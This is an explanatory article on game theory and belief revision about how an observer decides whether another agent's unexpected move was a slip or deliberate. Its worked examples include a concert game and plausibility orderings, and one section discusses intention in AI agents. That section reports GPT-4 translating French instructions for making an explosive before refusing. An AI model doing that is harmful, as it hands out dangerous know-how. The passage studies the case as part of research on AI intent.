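# Mistake or deliberate choice: how agents interpret another agent's unexpected actions

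## What another agent's unexpected action leaves open

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several agents, called players, make choices and the result for each depends on what the others do. Players often move in sequence, so a player about to act has already seen some of the others' actions. Those actions are evidence about what the others are trying to do, and so about what they will do next.

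Suppose an observer is confident that it knows another agent's plan, then sees that agent do something the plan ruled out. The agent may have had that plan and made a mistake in carrying it out, or it may have acted deliberately and the observer was wrong about the plan all along. The action looks the same either way, but the two explanations can predict different next moves, and an observer who has to respond must act on one of them.

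The problem belongs to epistemic game theory, which studies how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality influence their choices (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). In *Belief revision in games* (1998), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that whether a choice in a game is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for changing them after a surprise.

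### The concert game

A small game called the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option shows the difficulty. The textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) uses it as a leading example, and *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) presents it as a choice between two concerts.

Ann moves first. She can stay out, in which case the game ends and she and Bob get 2 each. Or she can enter. Bob sees her enter, and then the two of them choose at the same moment, without consulting, between a Chopin concert and a Mozart concert. The payoffs after entry are these, with Ann's first:

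| | Bob chooses Chopin | Bob chooses Mozart |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses Chopin | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses Mozart | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both would rather meet than miss each other, but Ann prefers to meet at Chopin and Bob at Mozart. Both know all the numbers.

Bob is certain that Ann will stay out and that, if she did enter, she would choose Mozart. Both beliefs are sensible about someone who expects Bob to choose Mozart, since entering would then earn her at most 1 and staying out earns her 2.

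Ann enters.

If she slipped, for example by pressing the wrong button, Bob has learned nothing new about her plan. The plan he ascribed to her calls for Mozart in this situation, so he should choose Mozart and collect 3.

If Ann entered deliberately, she gave up a guaranteed 2. Entering and then choosing Mozart can earn her at most 1, so no belief about Bob could make that plan optimal. Entering and then choosing Chopin can earn her 3. If Ann is rational, meaning that she plans optimally given her beliefs and then acts as planned, she must therefore be planning to choose Chopin. Bob should choose Chopin too and earn 1, because he would be alone at Mozart and earn 0.

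Let p be the probability Bob now gives to Ann choosing Chopin. Chopin has an expected value of p for him, and Mozart has an expected value of 3(1 − p), so Chopin is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. If Bob finds the two explanations equally likely, he should still go to Mozart, because going there with Ann is worth three times as much to him as going to Chopin with her.

If Bob explains Ann's action as a slip, he goes to Mozart only because of the plan he had ascribed to her beforehand. Had he thought "she will stay out, but if she were in she would choose Chopin", he would go to Chopin under either explanation and would not need to decide between them. The choice of explanation matters when the old plan and the plan that would make sense of the new action differ on what Ann will do next.

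### Trees, strategies and equilibria

A game tree shows who can do what, and when (Battigalli, 2026, *Introduction to Game Theory*). In the concert game, the tree forks at Ann's first move. One branch ends the game, and the other leads to the simultaneous choice, which has four possible outcomes, so the game has five possible plays. The part that begins after Ann enters is itself a game, called a subgame.

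A strategy is a plan with an instruction for every point in the tree where a player might have to act, including points the player cannot reach by following it. Ann has four strategies, because she can enter or stay out and can combine either with Chopin or Mozart. One of them is "Stay out, and choose Mozart if in", even though Ann never gets to choose Mozart if she stays out.

That second half may look like pedantry. *Sequential Games* shows how it arises naturally when Ann plans from the end of the game back to the start. Let q be the probability she gives to Bob choosing Chopin. Once in, Chopin would be worth 3q to her and Mozart 1 − q, so she would choose Chopin if q is above 1/4 and Mozart if it is below. Then she compares the better of the two with the 2 she gets by staying out. Entering wins only if 3q is more than 2, that is, if q is above 2/3. Leaving ties aside, her best plan is:

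- to stay out, and choose Mozart if in, when q is below 1/4;
- to stay out, and choose Chopin if in, when q is between 1/4 and 2/3;
- to enter and choose Chopin when q is above 2/3.

"Enter and choose Mozart" is not her best plan for any value of q, and Bob relies on this if he decides that she meant to enter.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In a game with several stages, this is a weak requirement. Suppose Ann stays out but would choose Chopin if she entered, while Bob would choose Mozart. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the two would miss each other and get nothing if Ann did enter. The Nash condition does not rule this out because the concert choice is off the expected path, meaning that play never reaches it if both follow their strategies.

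Subgame perfect equilibrium fixes this by also requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. This rules out the pair just described and leaves two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, Ann enters and both choose Chopin. In the other, which is the one Bob expected, Ann stays out, and both would choose Mozart if she entered. This second equilibrium depends on how Bob would respond to an entry that is not supposed to happen. Ann stays out because she thinks he would choose Mozart, which he would do because of what he would then think about her.

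So the equilibrium specifies that Bob chooses Mozart if Ann enters, but it gives him no reason to keep trusting an account of Ann that her entry has just contradicted.

Two styles of reasoning give conflicting grounds for interpreting an unexpected move. Backward induction solves a game from its last moves to its first, assuming rational play from each point on. Someone using it considers only what is still to come. Battigalli and De Vito describe the matching attitude to surprises, which is to treat an unexpected move as a deviation from the player's plan and expect no further deviations. In the concert game, Bob can therefore keep his belief that Ann will choose Mozart. He does not have to, since the subgame has an equilibrium at each concert and backward induction does not select between them.

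In forward induction, a player interprets another player's past move, where possible, as part of a rational plan and predicts later moves from that plan. Only one rational plan of Ann's includes entering, and it ends at Chopin, so if she enters, Bob expects her to go there. *Sequential Games* adds that if Ann foresees this reasoning, she enters, and the game has a single solution in which both go to Chopin.

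Assuming that the players are rational and believe each other to be rational does not settle the matter if that belief only has to hold at the start of the game. Bob can begin certain that Ann, being rational, will stay out. If she then enters, he can conclude that she is not following a rational plan and may well choose Mozart. *Sequential Games* shows that both of Bob's choices remain defensible under this weaker assumption.

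The same conflict can arise in pure competition, where the players are not trying to meet. Andrés Perea's *Tutorial on Epistemic Game Theory* (2018) gives an example. Barbara and a rival each name a price of 200, 300, 400 or 500 euros for painting a house. The lower price wins the job, and a coin toss settles a tie. Before the bidding, a colleague offers Barbara 350 euros to repair a car instead. The rival expects her to accept, but then learns that she has refused.

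If Barbara's refusal was a mistake, the rival should expect her to bid sensibly now. Sensible bidders undercut each other, so she will ask 200 or 300, and the rival's best price is 200. If she refused on purpose, she must hope to earn more than 350. Only a price of 400 could earn her that, because at 500 she can at best tie, which earns her 250 on average. The rival should then ask 300 and take the job. Perea considers both ways of revising the belief plausible.

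### Why Bayes' rule gives no answer

Learning from evidence normally has a standard recipe. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, gives the probability of A once E has happened as

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Let E be "Ann enters" and A be "Ann chooses Chopin". Bob was certain that Ann would stay out, so for him P(E) and P(A and E) were both 0, and to apply the rule he would have to divide 0 by 0.

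Bob's new probability for Chopin, x, must satisfy x × P(E) = P(A and E). Because Bob gave E probability 0, this becomes x × 0 = 0, which is true for every x between 0 and 1. His earlier beliefs fit x = 0, if he sees the action as a slip, as well as they fit x = 1, if he sees it as deliberate, so they don't determine his new probability even if they were perfectly consistent.

An obvious reply is that Bob should never have been certain that Ann would not enter. Suppose he had given a probability of 2 per cent to Ann entering on purpose for Chopin, and 1 per cent to her entering by mistake and then choosing Mozart. Given that she enters, the probability of Chopin is then 2/3, which is below 3/4, so Bob goes to Mozart. If the 2 per cent were 4 per cent, the probability would be 4/5 and he would go to Chopin. His decision therefore depends on the ratio between two small probabilities that hardly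 mattered to him until Ann entered. The reply is good if Bob has some record of how often people make such mistakes. Without one, he faces the original question again when he chooses his starting probabilities.

Zero probabilities are also hard to avoid in the theory itself. In an equilibrium without randomisation, each player is certain of what the others will do, so every departure from the expected path has probability zero. *Sequential Games* says that a player who meets completely unexpected information forms "brand new" beliefs, which the rules of conditional probability do not constrain. These beliefs must still fit what has happened, so Bob cannot go on believing that Ann stayed out. He then updates his new belief by those rules until something contradicts it too.

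Bob therefore needs a theory of belief revision, an account of which beliefs to give up and which to keep when the evidence shows that they can't all be true. Before Ann moved, he believed that she planned to stay out and that she would do what she planned. When she enters, he learns that at least one of these beliefs was false, but not which. He can treat the move as a slip and keep his belief about her plan, accepting that she failed once to carry it out. Or he can treat it as deliberate and conclude that he was wrong about the plan, while still believing that she does what she plans.

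Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) proposed that forward induction is best understood as a set of assumptions about how players revise their beliefs. In *Plausibility Orderings in Dynamic Games*, Perea (2014) examined forms of forward and backward induction as belief revision policies and asked whether a ranking of situations from most to least plausible could represent them.

### What a wrong reading costs

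Bob can misread Ann's unexpected action in two ways, and in the concert game both send the players to different concerts, where each gets 0. If Ann slipped and Bob thinks she acted deliberately, he goes to Chopin while she goes to Mozart. A correct reading would have given him 3 and her 1. If she acted deliberately and Bob thinks she slipped, he goes to Mozart while she goes to Chopin, so he loses 1 and she loses 3.

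Bob's interpretation of Ann's entry can affect the outcome before anyone makes a mistake, because Ann considers it when she chooses. If she expects him to treat her entry as deliberate, she enters, and she gets 3 while he gets 1. If she expects him to treat it as a slip and go to Mozart, entering can earn her at most 1, so she stays out and both get 2. Bob is therefore better off when Ann believes he would mistake a deliberate entry for a slip. Suppose they play every week and normally Ann stays out. If Bob treats every entry as deliberate and goes along with it, Ann can gain 1 each week by entering, and Bob loses 1.

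In other cooperative arrangements, agents usually retaliate against a deliberate breach rather than go along with it, so treating a breach as a mistake invites exploitation. Suppose two fishing crews have agreed to leave a spawning ground alone, and one morning a boat from the first crew is there. If the boat drifted in after its engine failed, and the second crew responds by fishing the ground too, the agreement collapses even though both crews wanted to keep it. But if the boat came to poach and the second crew assumes it drifted, the poachers keep their catch and have good reason to come back.

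## What makes an action a mistake: the difference between plan and behaviour

To say that Ann slipped when she entered, Bob needs separate descriptions of what she planned and what she did. Most models in epistemic game theory can include only one of these descriptions, but Battigalli and De Vito designed theirs to include both.

### Plans as beliefs about oneself

A model of this kind is a list of possible states of the world. Each state describes every player's behaviour and type. A player's behaviour is what she would actually do at every point that a strategy covers. Her type is a full description of what she believes, at each point in the game, about what everyone will do and how the other players think.

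"Everyone" includes herself, and her plan consists of her beliefs about her own behaviour. When Ann plans to stay out, she is certain that she will stay out, even though deciding to do something feels different from predicting it. Because beliefs can be false, the model can contain a state in which Ann is certain that she will stay out and then enters.

A player plans optimally if, at every point where she might act, the action she expects to take is the best one given her beliefs about the others and about her own later moves. She is consistent if her behaviour matches her plan at every point. Rationality, in the sense already used for Ann, requires both. Someone who plans optimally but then presses the wrong button is therefore irrational in this sense, even though her reasoning is sound.

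Suppose Ann plans to stay out, and to choose Mozart if in, and that this plan is optimal given her beliefs. Her behaviour could take four forms:

| What Ann would do | Match with her plan | What Bob sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out; Mozart if in | Complete | Nothing unexpected |
| Enter, then choose Mozart | One deviation | An unexpected entry, then the choice he had ascribed to her |
| Enter, then choose Chopin | Two deviations | The same actions as a rational plan to enter for Chopin |
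| Stay out; Chopin if in | One deviation, at a point she never reaches | Nothing unexpected |

Ann is rational only in the first row. In the second row, she is inconsistent overall but consistent once she has entered, and Bob relies on that later consistency when he treats her entry as a slip.

Bob also relies on Ann's beliefs about him being independent of her own actions, which is required for a plan to count as optimal. His strategy already covers what he would do if she entered, so she learns nothing new about it by entering. Suppose instead that Ann initially gives a 90 per cent chance that Bob would choose Chopin if she entered, but would put it at 10 per cent once in. Before she enters, entering and choosing Chopin has an expected payoff of 2.7. But she can foresee that once in she would prefer Mozart, so she stays out, wishing she could commit herself to Chopin. When the condition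 holds, a slip does not change her beliefs about Bob, so if Mozart was her best choice before the slip, it still is.

In the older models, which Battigalli and De Vito call standard, a player has beliefs only about the other players, so a single strategy represents both her plan and her behaviour. In every state, the players do what they plan, and all of them are sure of this. So when Bob sees Ann enter, he has to conclude that she planned to enter.

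Bob can still think Ann is irrational. If he thinks her strategy was "enter and choose Mozart", he will go to Mozart, just as he would if he thought she had slipped. But no belief could justify that plan, and the ordinary explanation is that she had a sensible plan and pressed the wrong button. A standard model cannot distinguish between these explanations, so nobody can use it to study what happens when Bob is certain that Ann plans well but not that she always does what she plans.

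Battigalli and De Vito grant that the standard models are simpler and are adequate for analysing players who maximise their expected payoff. They also grant that an experimenter could in principle measure the beliefs in these models by offering side bets. They favour the richer model mainly for what it can express.

*Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) separates plan from behaviour differently. It attaches an intended action directly to each type, without explaining it through beliefs, and lets payoffs depend on both intended and actual actions. It can therefore describe someone who intends to exercise and then doesn't, or a player who enjoys surprising an opponent. But it requires intended and actual actions to coincide in equilibrium, so an equilibrium cannot include a slip.

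### Six explanations of a surprising action

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by comparing what a person intended with what happened. If the person did not intend to act at all, the movement was involuntary. If the action did not go as planned, it was a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the action went as planned but did not achieve what the person wanted, the plan was probably at fault. Reason uses the word "mistake" only for faulty plans, whereas game theorists usually use it for slips. The terms "slip" and "planning error" avoid this confusion.

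If Ann slipped, she made an error in execution, and Bob would naturally predict that she will go back to her plan. She may also try to undo what she did. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that agents keep track of whether their attempts to carry out an intention succeed. Whether Bob should expect another slip depends on what caused the first. Reason argues that errors are not random, and that the same situations keep producing the same errors in different people. British studies of trains that had passed signals at danger traced a very large share of the cases to a small number of signals, which suggests badly placed signals rather than careless drivers. If Ann entered because someone had swapped the labels on her buttons, and the labels on the concert buttons are swapped too, she will try to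 go to the Mozart concert and end up at the Chopin concert.

Ann may have done nothing unexpected, and the mistake may be Bob's for misreading the screen. Battigalli and De Vito leave this possibility out because everyone in the games they study sees past actions correctly. But it could happen at the fishing ground, where the second crew might mistake a stranger's boat for one of the first crew's in fog. The first crew would still be keeping the agreement and would go on keeping it. It would not know there was anything to explain, so any retaliation would look unprovoked. Misperception can also hide a deviation. Reason reports that train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because they are used to meeting a green one there. An observer who is very sure of another agent's plan could similarly fail to notice a departure from it.

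Ann may also have meant to enter but planned badly. She may have miscalculated and concluded that entering for Mozart was worth more than 2. Her behaviour would then be consistent with her plan, but the plan would not be optimal. Bob should expect her to follow it and go to Mozart, as he would after a slip. If they play every week, though, he should expect different things in later weeks, because a slip with no lasting cause is unlikely to recur, while a faulty calculation gives the same result every time until she finds the error, which can take a long time. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that planning errors are much harder to detect than slips, and that people may still dispute them after someone has pointed them out.

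An agent with a false belief can still reason correctly and carry out its plan correctly. Battigalli and De Vito give an example in which Ann and Bob take turns and either can stop the game. Ann gets 2 if she stops at her first turn, 0 if Bob stops at his first, 1 if she stops at her second, 0 if Bob stops at his second, and 3 if nobody stops. Bob does better by stopping at his last turn, so Ann has a good reason to continue at the start only if she naively expects him never to stop. She still counts as rational if she believes this, because the definition of rationality concerns how she uses her beliefs, not whether they are true.

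If Bob explains Ann's first move by this naive belief, he expects her to continue at her second turn too, so he continues now and plans to stop at his last turn. If he explains the move as a slip, he expects her to stop at her next turn, so he stops now. Telling Ann the truth about Bob would have prevented the move by changing her plan if she had acted on the naive belief, but not if her finger had slipped.

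Bob may instead be wrong about what Ann wants. Suppose that staying out is worth 0 to her and not 2, because she can't bear another evening at home. Entering is then her best move whatever she expects Bob to do, so he can't infer from it which concert she will choose. He can conclude from "she meant to enter" that "she will go to Chopin" only if he knows her payoffs. Ann has made no mistake here, and neither has an agent that breaks a rule on purpose because it wants something the rule forbids. Safety specialists call such deliberate rule-breaking a violation and distinguish it from an error, as OSHwiki, an encyclopedia of workplace safety, explains. The agent can be expected to go on pursuing its real goal, so the observer has to work out what that goal is.

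Finally, Ann may have entered to tell Bob that she is heading for Chopin. Her action is then deliberate, and Bob can expect her to go on to Chopin, but her plan depends on his getting the message. If she finds out that he wasn't watching, she has a reason to change it. Signals can also mislead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a spy whose signals steer enemy submarines into minefields. A captain who correctly judges such a signal to be deliberate, but mistakes the spy for a friend, will be badly wrong about what happens next.

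### Hard cases

These distinctions are harder to apply to habits than to a finger that hits the wrong button. In *Agency and Mistakes*, the philosopher Santiago Amaya imagines someone who decides in the morning to have a milkshake for lunch. At noon he leaves the office still thinking about his work, walks out of habit to his usual salad bar, and remembers the milkshake only after he has finished his salad. This is a slip, since he never changed his plan. But whereas Ann returns to her plan right after pressing the wrong button, he goes in, orders and eats. A friend who expected him to correct his course along the way would be wrong. Amaya notes in *The Argument from Slips* that a slip can be indistinguishable from a successful action to the person who makes it. After a habitual slip, then, the best prediction is that the agent will continue the habit until something reminds them of the plan.

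A great deal can depend on whether observers judge an act to be a slip. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya discusses the killing of Oscar Grant, whom the police officer Johannes Mehserle shot on a train platform in Oakland, California, on 1 January 2009. Mehserle had warned Grant that he would use his Taser, and said afterwards that he had confused it with his gun. The prosecution found this unreasonable because the two weapons feel different and he carried them on opposite sides of his body, so drawing each took a different movement. The defence pointed to his training, which included many hours with the gun and only a few with the Taser, and to his shocked reaction after the shot.

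The two sides also argued over similar cases. The prosecution said the officer wore the weapons next to each other in all six mix-ups the defence cited. Before sentencing, two more cases came to light in which the officer wore them on opposite sides. The trial ended in a conviction for manslaughter.

Amaya treats the shooting as a slip, but allows that Mehserle's state of mind may have been different and insists that calling it a slip does not excuse it. Mehserle drew the gun smoothly and skilfully, much as he would have if he had meant to shoot. A well-practised habit produces movements that look just like intended ones, so fluency is poor evidence that an action was deliberate. The training record, the warning beforehand and the reaction afterwards are better evidence of whether it was.

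Someone determined to find a purpose behind a slip can usually find one. Sigmund Freud explained slips by hidden motives, which would make many of them actions with a different goal. Amaya objects that the supposed motive often appears nowhere else in the person's life, whereas anyone can observe the lunchtime habit. Before ascribing a new goal to an agent, observers can therefore check whether that goal would explain any of the agent's other actions.

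A plan changed midway can look like a slip. Suppose someone who planned to buy a milkshake reaches the right restaurant, sees a cheap lunch deal that includes a soda, and orders it instead. He changed his plan if he compared the deal with the milkshake and preferred the deal, but he slipped if he didn't think of the milkshake at all. Reminding him of the milkshake would show which happened, because he would regret missing it only if he had slipped. The definition of a slip therefore compares an action with the agent's plan at that moment rather than an earlier plan.

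In Bratman's theory of intention, an intention is a commitment, and an agent that has made one does not reconsider all its options at every moment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this view to AI agents. If an agent departs from a settled plan and nothing has happened to make it reconsider, the departure is more likely to be a slip.

Sometimes there is no earlier plan to compare an action with. Battigalli and De Vito consider players who cannot foresee how they would revise their beliefs if someone surprised them. Such a player plans only for what she thinks the others might do, and has to plan again after a surprise.

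Suppose next that Ann has decided to enter, but her elbow knocks the button before she can press it. Entering was optimal, and her plan and behaviour agree, so she is consistent and rational by the definitions even though she entered by accident. Philosophers know this problem from Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that he loses his grip. The definitions require only that plan and action match, not that the plan produced the action. This is a serious gap when assigning blame, but it hardly matters for predicting Ann's next move, since she still plans to go to Chopin.

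A deliberate act disguised as a slip is not a slip, because the pretence is part of the plan. How much to suspect such a pretence depends on what the agent would gain from it. The poachers want the second crew to believe that their engine failed. Ann has the opposite motive. If Bob thinks she entered by accident, he will go to Mozart, where she would get 1. If she really did slip but persuades him that she meant it, he will go to Chopin, where she can join him and get 3. Bob and the second crew should therefore give little weight to what they are told, whether it is Ann's "I meant to do that" or the poachers' "it was an accident". Actions that don't fit the story, such as setting nets from a boat that is supposedly adrift, are better evidence.

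### Intention and plans in artificial agents

Ward and colleagues wanted a definition of intention that researchers could apply to machine-learning systems without looking inside them. Their basic idea is that an agent intended to cause an outcome if the outcome was its reason for acting. The test is whether some other action would have been just as good for the agent if that action had also led to the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends their growth.

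In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π, a rule that fixes what it does given what it observes. It intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′, with Y held as π would have made it,

and no smaller set would do. The last condition keeps out side effects. If Ann enters because she is sure of meeting Bob at Chopin, she intends to get her 3, since staying out would be just as good if it also brought her 3. She does not intend Bob to end up with 1 instead of 2. If he were going to get 1 anyway, she would still rather enter.

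An agent's intentions depend on what it believes about the world. Ward and colleagues use a familiar philosophical example in which Louis is driving to kill his uncle, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and hits and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over.

This causal definition identifies which results of an action the agent was trying to achieve, while Battigalli and De Vito's definition concerns whether the agent did what it planned. Ward and colleagues assume that the agent's decision follows its policy, so they would have to add a chance event between the decision and its effects to represent a slip.

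Since an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which brings the outcome about by other means and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with the causal definition if the system always chooses optimally, however its surroundings change, and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One AI agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, changed course and so passed the test.

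The test is less clear-cut for language models, because an intervention meant to change only one belief can also change the model's other beliefs or its goals. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until then, which would make the first answer a case of false belief. Or the sentence may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, which would be a change of goal.

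More recent work still relies on behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of intent from Ward and colleagues because the definition makes no claims about mental states, and uses it to avoid counting accidental misleading as deception. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) measures how much an agent's choices could affect the chance of an event, and how close its actual choices came to making the event as likely as possible. High values of both are evidence that the agent was aiming at the event.

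An agent without an explicit plan may have no plan from which it could deviate. Treating its policy as the plan would make slips impossible, as they are in the standard models of games, because a policy describes what the system would do in each situation and so always agrees with its behaviour. This is true even if the system acts partly at random. A language model, for example, picks its words partly by chance and occasionally picks an unlikely one. Battigalli and De Vito mention a looser notion of consistency for players who plan to randomise, under which any action with a positive probability in the plan counts as consistent. Under this notion, the unlikely word would still be consistent with the model's policy.

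An observer therefore needs a standard separate from the behaviour to call something a slip. Some agents write out a plan before they act, and the observer can compare their actions with it, though the plan may not be what controls those actions. This comparison is hard to make in plain conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a chatbot does little except make statements, so when two of them conflict, it is unclear which one reflects its belief. Software agents offer better evidence because their actions can contradict their statements.

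Another standard is how the system itself has behaved when conditions changed. If it has kept working towards the same outcome through many interventions and then fails to do so once, it is reasonable to call that failure a slip.

A third way to judge intent is by the purpose of the design, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* does. This may suit questions of responsibility, but it can predict an agent's next move poorly. The purpose of CoinRun is to collect the coin, and an observer who took the first agent's run past the coin for a slip would have wrongly expected the agent to turn back.

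## Conditional beliefs and plausibility orderings

Before Ann moves, Bob is certain that she will stay out, but this does not determine what he would think if she entered. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, notes that two people with the same beliefs can revise them differently, because each holds some of them more firmly than the other does. So to predict Bob's reaction, we need to know both his current beliefs and his conditional beliefs, meaning what he would believe if he learned a given fact, including one he now rules out. *Belief Revision I The AGM Theory* (2013) makes the same point about belief revision in general.

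The simplest logical models of belief contain nothing of this kind. They list the possible worlds, or complete descriptions of how things might be, that an agent has not ruled out. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them, and learning a fact removes the worlds where it is false. If Bob has ruled out every world in which Ann enters, learning that she has entered leaves him with no worlds. Every statement is true in all the worlds on an empty list, so he believes both that she will choose Chopin and that she won't. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) illustrate the same problem in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* with a woman who is sure she locked her office and then hears that the door is open.

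### Ranking the worlds

A plausibility model avoids the collapse by keeping the worlds an agent disbelieves and ranking them. It consists of a set W of worlds, a record of which statements are true in each world, and an ordering of the worlds for each agent. The notation w ≼ v means that the agent finds w at least as plausible as v, and w ≺ v means that it finds w more plausible. The ordering must cover every pair of worlds and be transitive, so if w is at least as plausible as v, and v as u, then w is at least as plausible as u. Every non-empty set of worlds E must have at least one most plausible member, and min(E) denotes the set of all such members.

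Two definitions then do most of the work:

- An agent believes φ if φ is true in every world in min(W).
- An agent believes φ conditional on E if φ is true in every world in min(E).

An agent believes a claim conditional on a new fact if the claim holds in all the most plausible worlds that fit the fact. The worlds that fit keep their original order.

Three worlds are enough for the concert game:

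| World | Ann's plan | What Ann does |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Stay out; Mozart if in | Stays out |
| w2 | Stay out; Mozart if in | Enters by mistake, then chooses Mozart |
| w3 | Enter, then choose Chopin | Enters, then chooses Chopin |

Suppose first that Bob has the slip-first order, w1 ≺ w2 ≺ w3. The most plausible world is w1, so he believes Ann plans to stay out and will do so. When she enters, he rules out w1. The most plausible remaining world is w2, so he believes she slipped, and he goes to Mozart.

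If he instead has the choice-first order, w1 ≺ w3 ≺ w2, his initial beliefs are the same, because w1 is still the most plausible world. But when he rules out w1, the most plausible remaining world is w3, so he believes that Ann meant to enter, and he goes to Chopin.

He could also rank w2 and w3 as equally plausible. Then, after she entered, he would believe that she had entered but have no opinion about why.

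Bob initially believes that Ann planned to stay out, which is true in w1 and w2, and that she does what she plans, which is true in w1 and w3. The slip-first and choice-first orders differ in how firmly he holds each belief. Camargo measures firmness by giving each world a number, with 0 for the most plausible, and says that an agent holds a belief to degree x if it is true in every world numbered x or lower. If the worlds in the slip-first order are numbered 0, 1 and 2, Bob holds the belief about Ann's plan to degree 1 and the belief that she does what she plans only to degree 0. When her entry forces him to give up one of these beliefs, he gives up the one he holds less firmly. In the choice-first order, the degrees are reversed.

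The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls information hard if it is true and no later evidence could overturn it, and soft if the agent might have to revise it. In the concert game, Ann's entry is hard information for Bob, so he rules out w1 permanently. His belief that she slipped is soft. If he has the slip-first order and later learns that she went to Chopin, he rules out w2 as well and concludes that she had meant to enter. *Keep 'hoping' for rationality* (2009) models the whole play of a game in this way, as a series of announcements that play has reached each successive point.

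The results also depend on which worlds the modeller includes. If the model leaves out w2, as the standard models of games do, Bob can never conclude that Ann slipped. The modeller could also add a fourth world, w4, in which Ann miscalculated and planned to enter for Mozart. If Bob ranks w2 and w4 as equally plausible and both above w3, he will expect Mozart after she enters without having decided whether she slipped or miscalculated.

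### The belief-revision postulates and Grove's theorem

Plausibility orderings are closely connected to an older theory of how a rational agent changes its mind. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published this theory, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. They represent an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows from it. K + p is the result of adding the sentence p to K and drawing the consequences, without removing anything. K * p is the result of revising K by p, which may involve removing some old beliefs to keep the set consistent.

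AGM revision has to satisfy eight postulates. Bonanno (2011), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II*, explains them one by one, and in slightly condensed form they are:

1. K * p includes everything that follows from it.
2. K * p includes p.
3. K * p includes nothing that is not in K + p.
4. If p is compatible with K, then K * p includes everything in K + p.
5. K * p is consistent, unless p is itself a contradiction.
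6. Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.
7. K * (p and q) includes nothing that is not in (K * p) + q.
8. If q is compatible with K * p, then K * (p and q) includes everything in (K * p) + q.

The third and fourth postulates limit what an agent may add or drop, but they do not constrain Bob's beliefs when Ann enters. Her entry contradicts K, so K + p is inconsistent and contains every sentence. The third postulate therefore excludes nothing, and the fourth does not apply. The second and fifth require Bob to believe that she entered and to keep his beliefs consistent, which he can do with either explanation.

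The last two postulates link his responses to different pieces of news. Suppose that if he learned Ann had entered, he would believe that she slipped and will choose Mozart. If he instead learned both that she had entered and that she would choose Mozart, he would still have to believe that she slipped. He could not switch to believing that she miscalculated, as in w4, because he would have believed the extra news after learning of her entry alone.

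The second postulate, which requires the agent to accept any new information, is the most controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. This requirement causes no problem in the concert game, since Bob sees Ann's move correctly. But the fishing crew that thinks it sees a familiar boat in fog should be free to doubt what it saw.

In *Two modellings for theory change*, Grove (1988) showed that if a way of revising K satisfies all eight postulates, the possible worlds can be ordered by plausibility, with the worlds that fit K at the top, so that K * p contains exactly what is true in the most plausible worlds where p is true. Conversely, every such ordering produces revisions that satisfy all eight postulates. Priest and Tanaka (1997), in *On an Error in Grove's Proof*, found a mistake in Grove's argument for this converse and gave two ways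 to repair it.

Grove's theorem covers an agent that could learn any sentence in its language, but a player in a game can learn only a few things. Bonanno therefore uses a version for finite sets of worlds and a limited list of things the player might learn. The player's reactions to the items on this list fit the AGM postulates exactly when the worlds can be ordered by plausibility so that, after learning any item, the player believes the actual world is among the most plausible ones that the item allows. Bonanno shows that a few natural assumptions about moves and plans, together with a rule from the theory of choice, guarantee such an ordering. According to this rule, the best option in a set is still the best after other options are removed. For example, if a slip is the best of ten explanations and new evidence eliminates five of the others, the slip is the best of the remaining five.

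Both of Bob's orders satisfy every postulate, so AGM provides no grounds for choosing between them. AGM also permits full-meet revision, in which an agent that learns something incompatible with its beliefs keeps only the new fact and what follows from it. Bob would then rank w2 and w3 equally and have no opinion about which is the actual world. An ordering describes how Bob would interpret Ann's entry, but the reasons for that interpretation must come from elsewhere, such as an assumption about the players' rationality, as in forward induction.

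Gärdenfors suggested, as a general guideline, that agents give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so they usually keep laws of nature and give up isolated facts. Bob might therefore keep the general belief that people do what they plan and give up his belief about Ann's plan for the evening. But another general truth is that people sometimes press the wrong button, and keeping that belief makes it easier to think that Ann slipped. So the guideline helps only if Bob already knows which generalisation matters here.

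### Conditional probability systems

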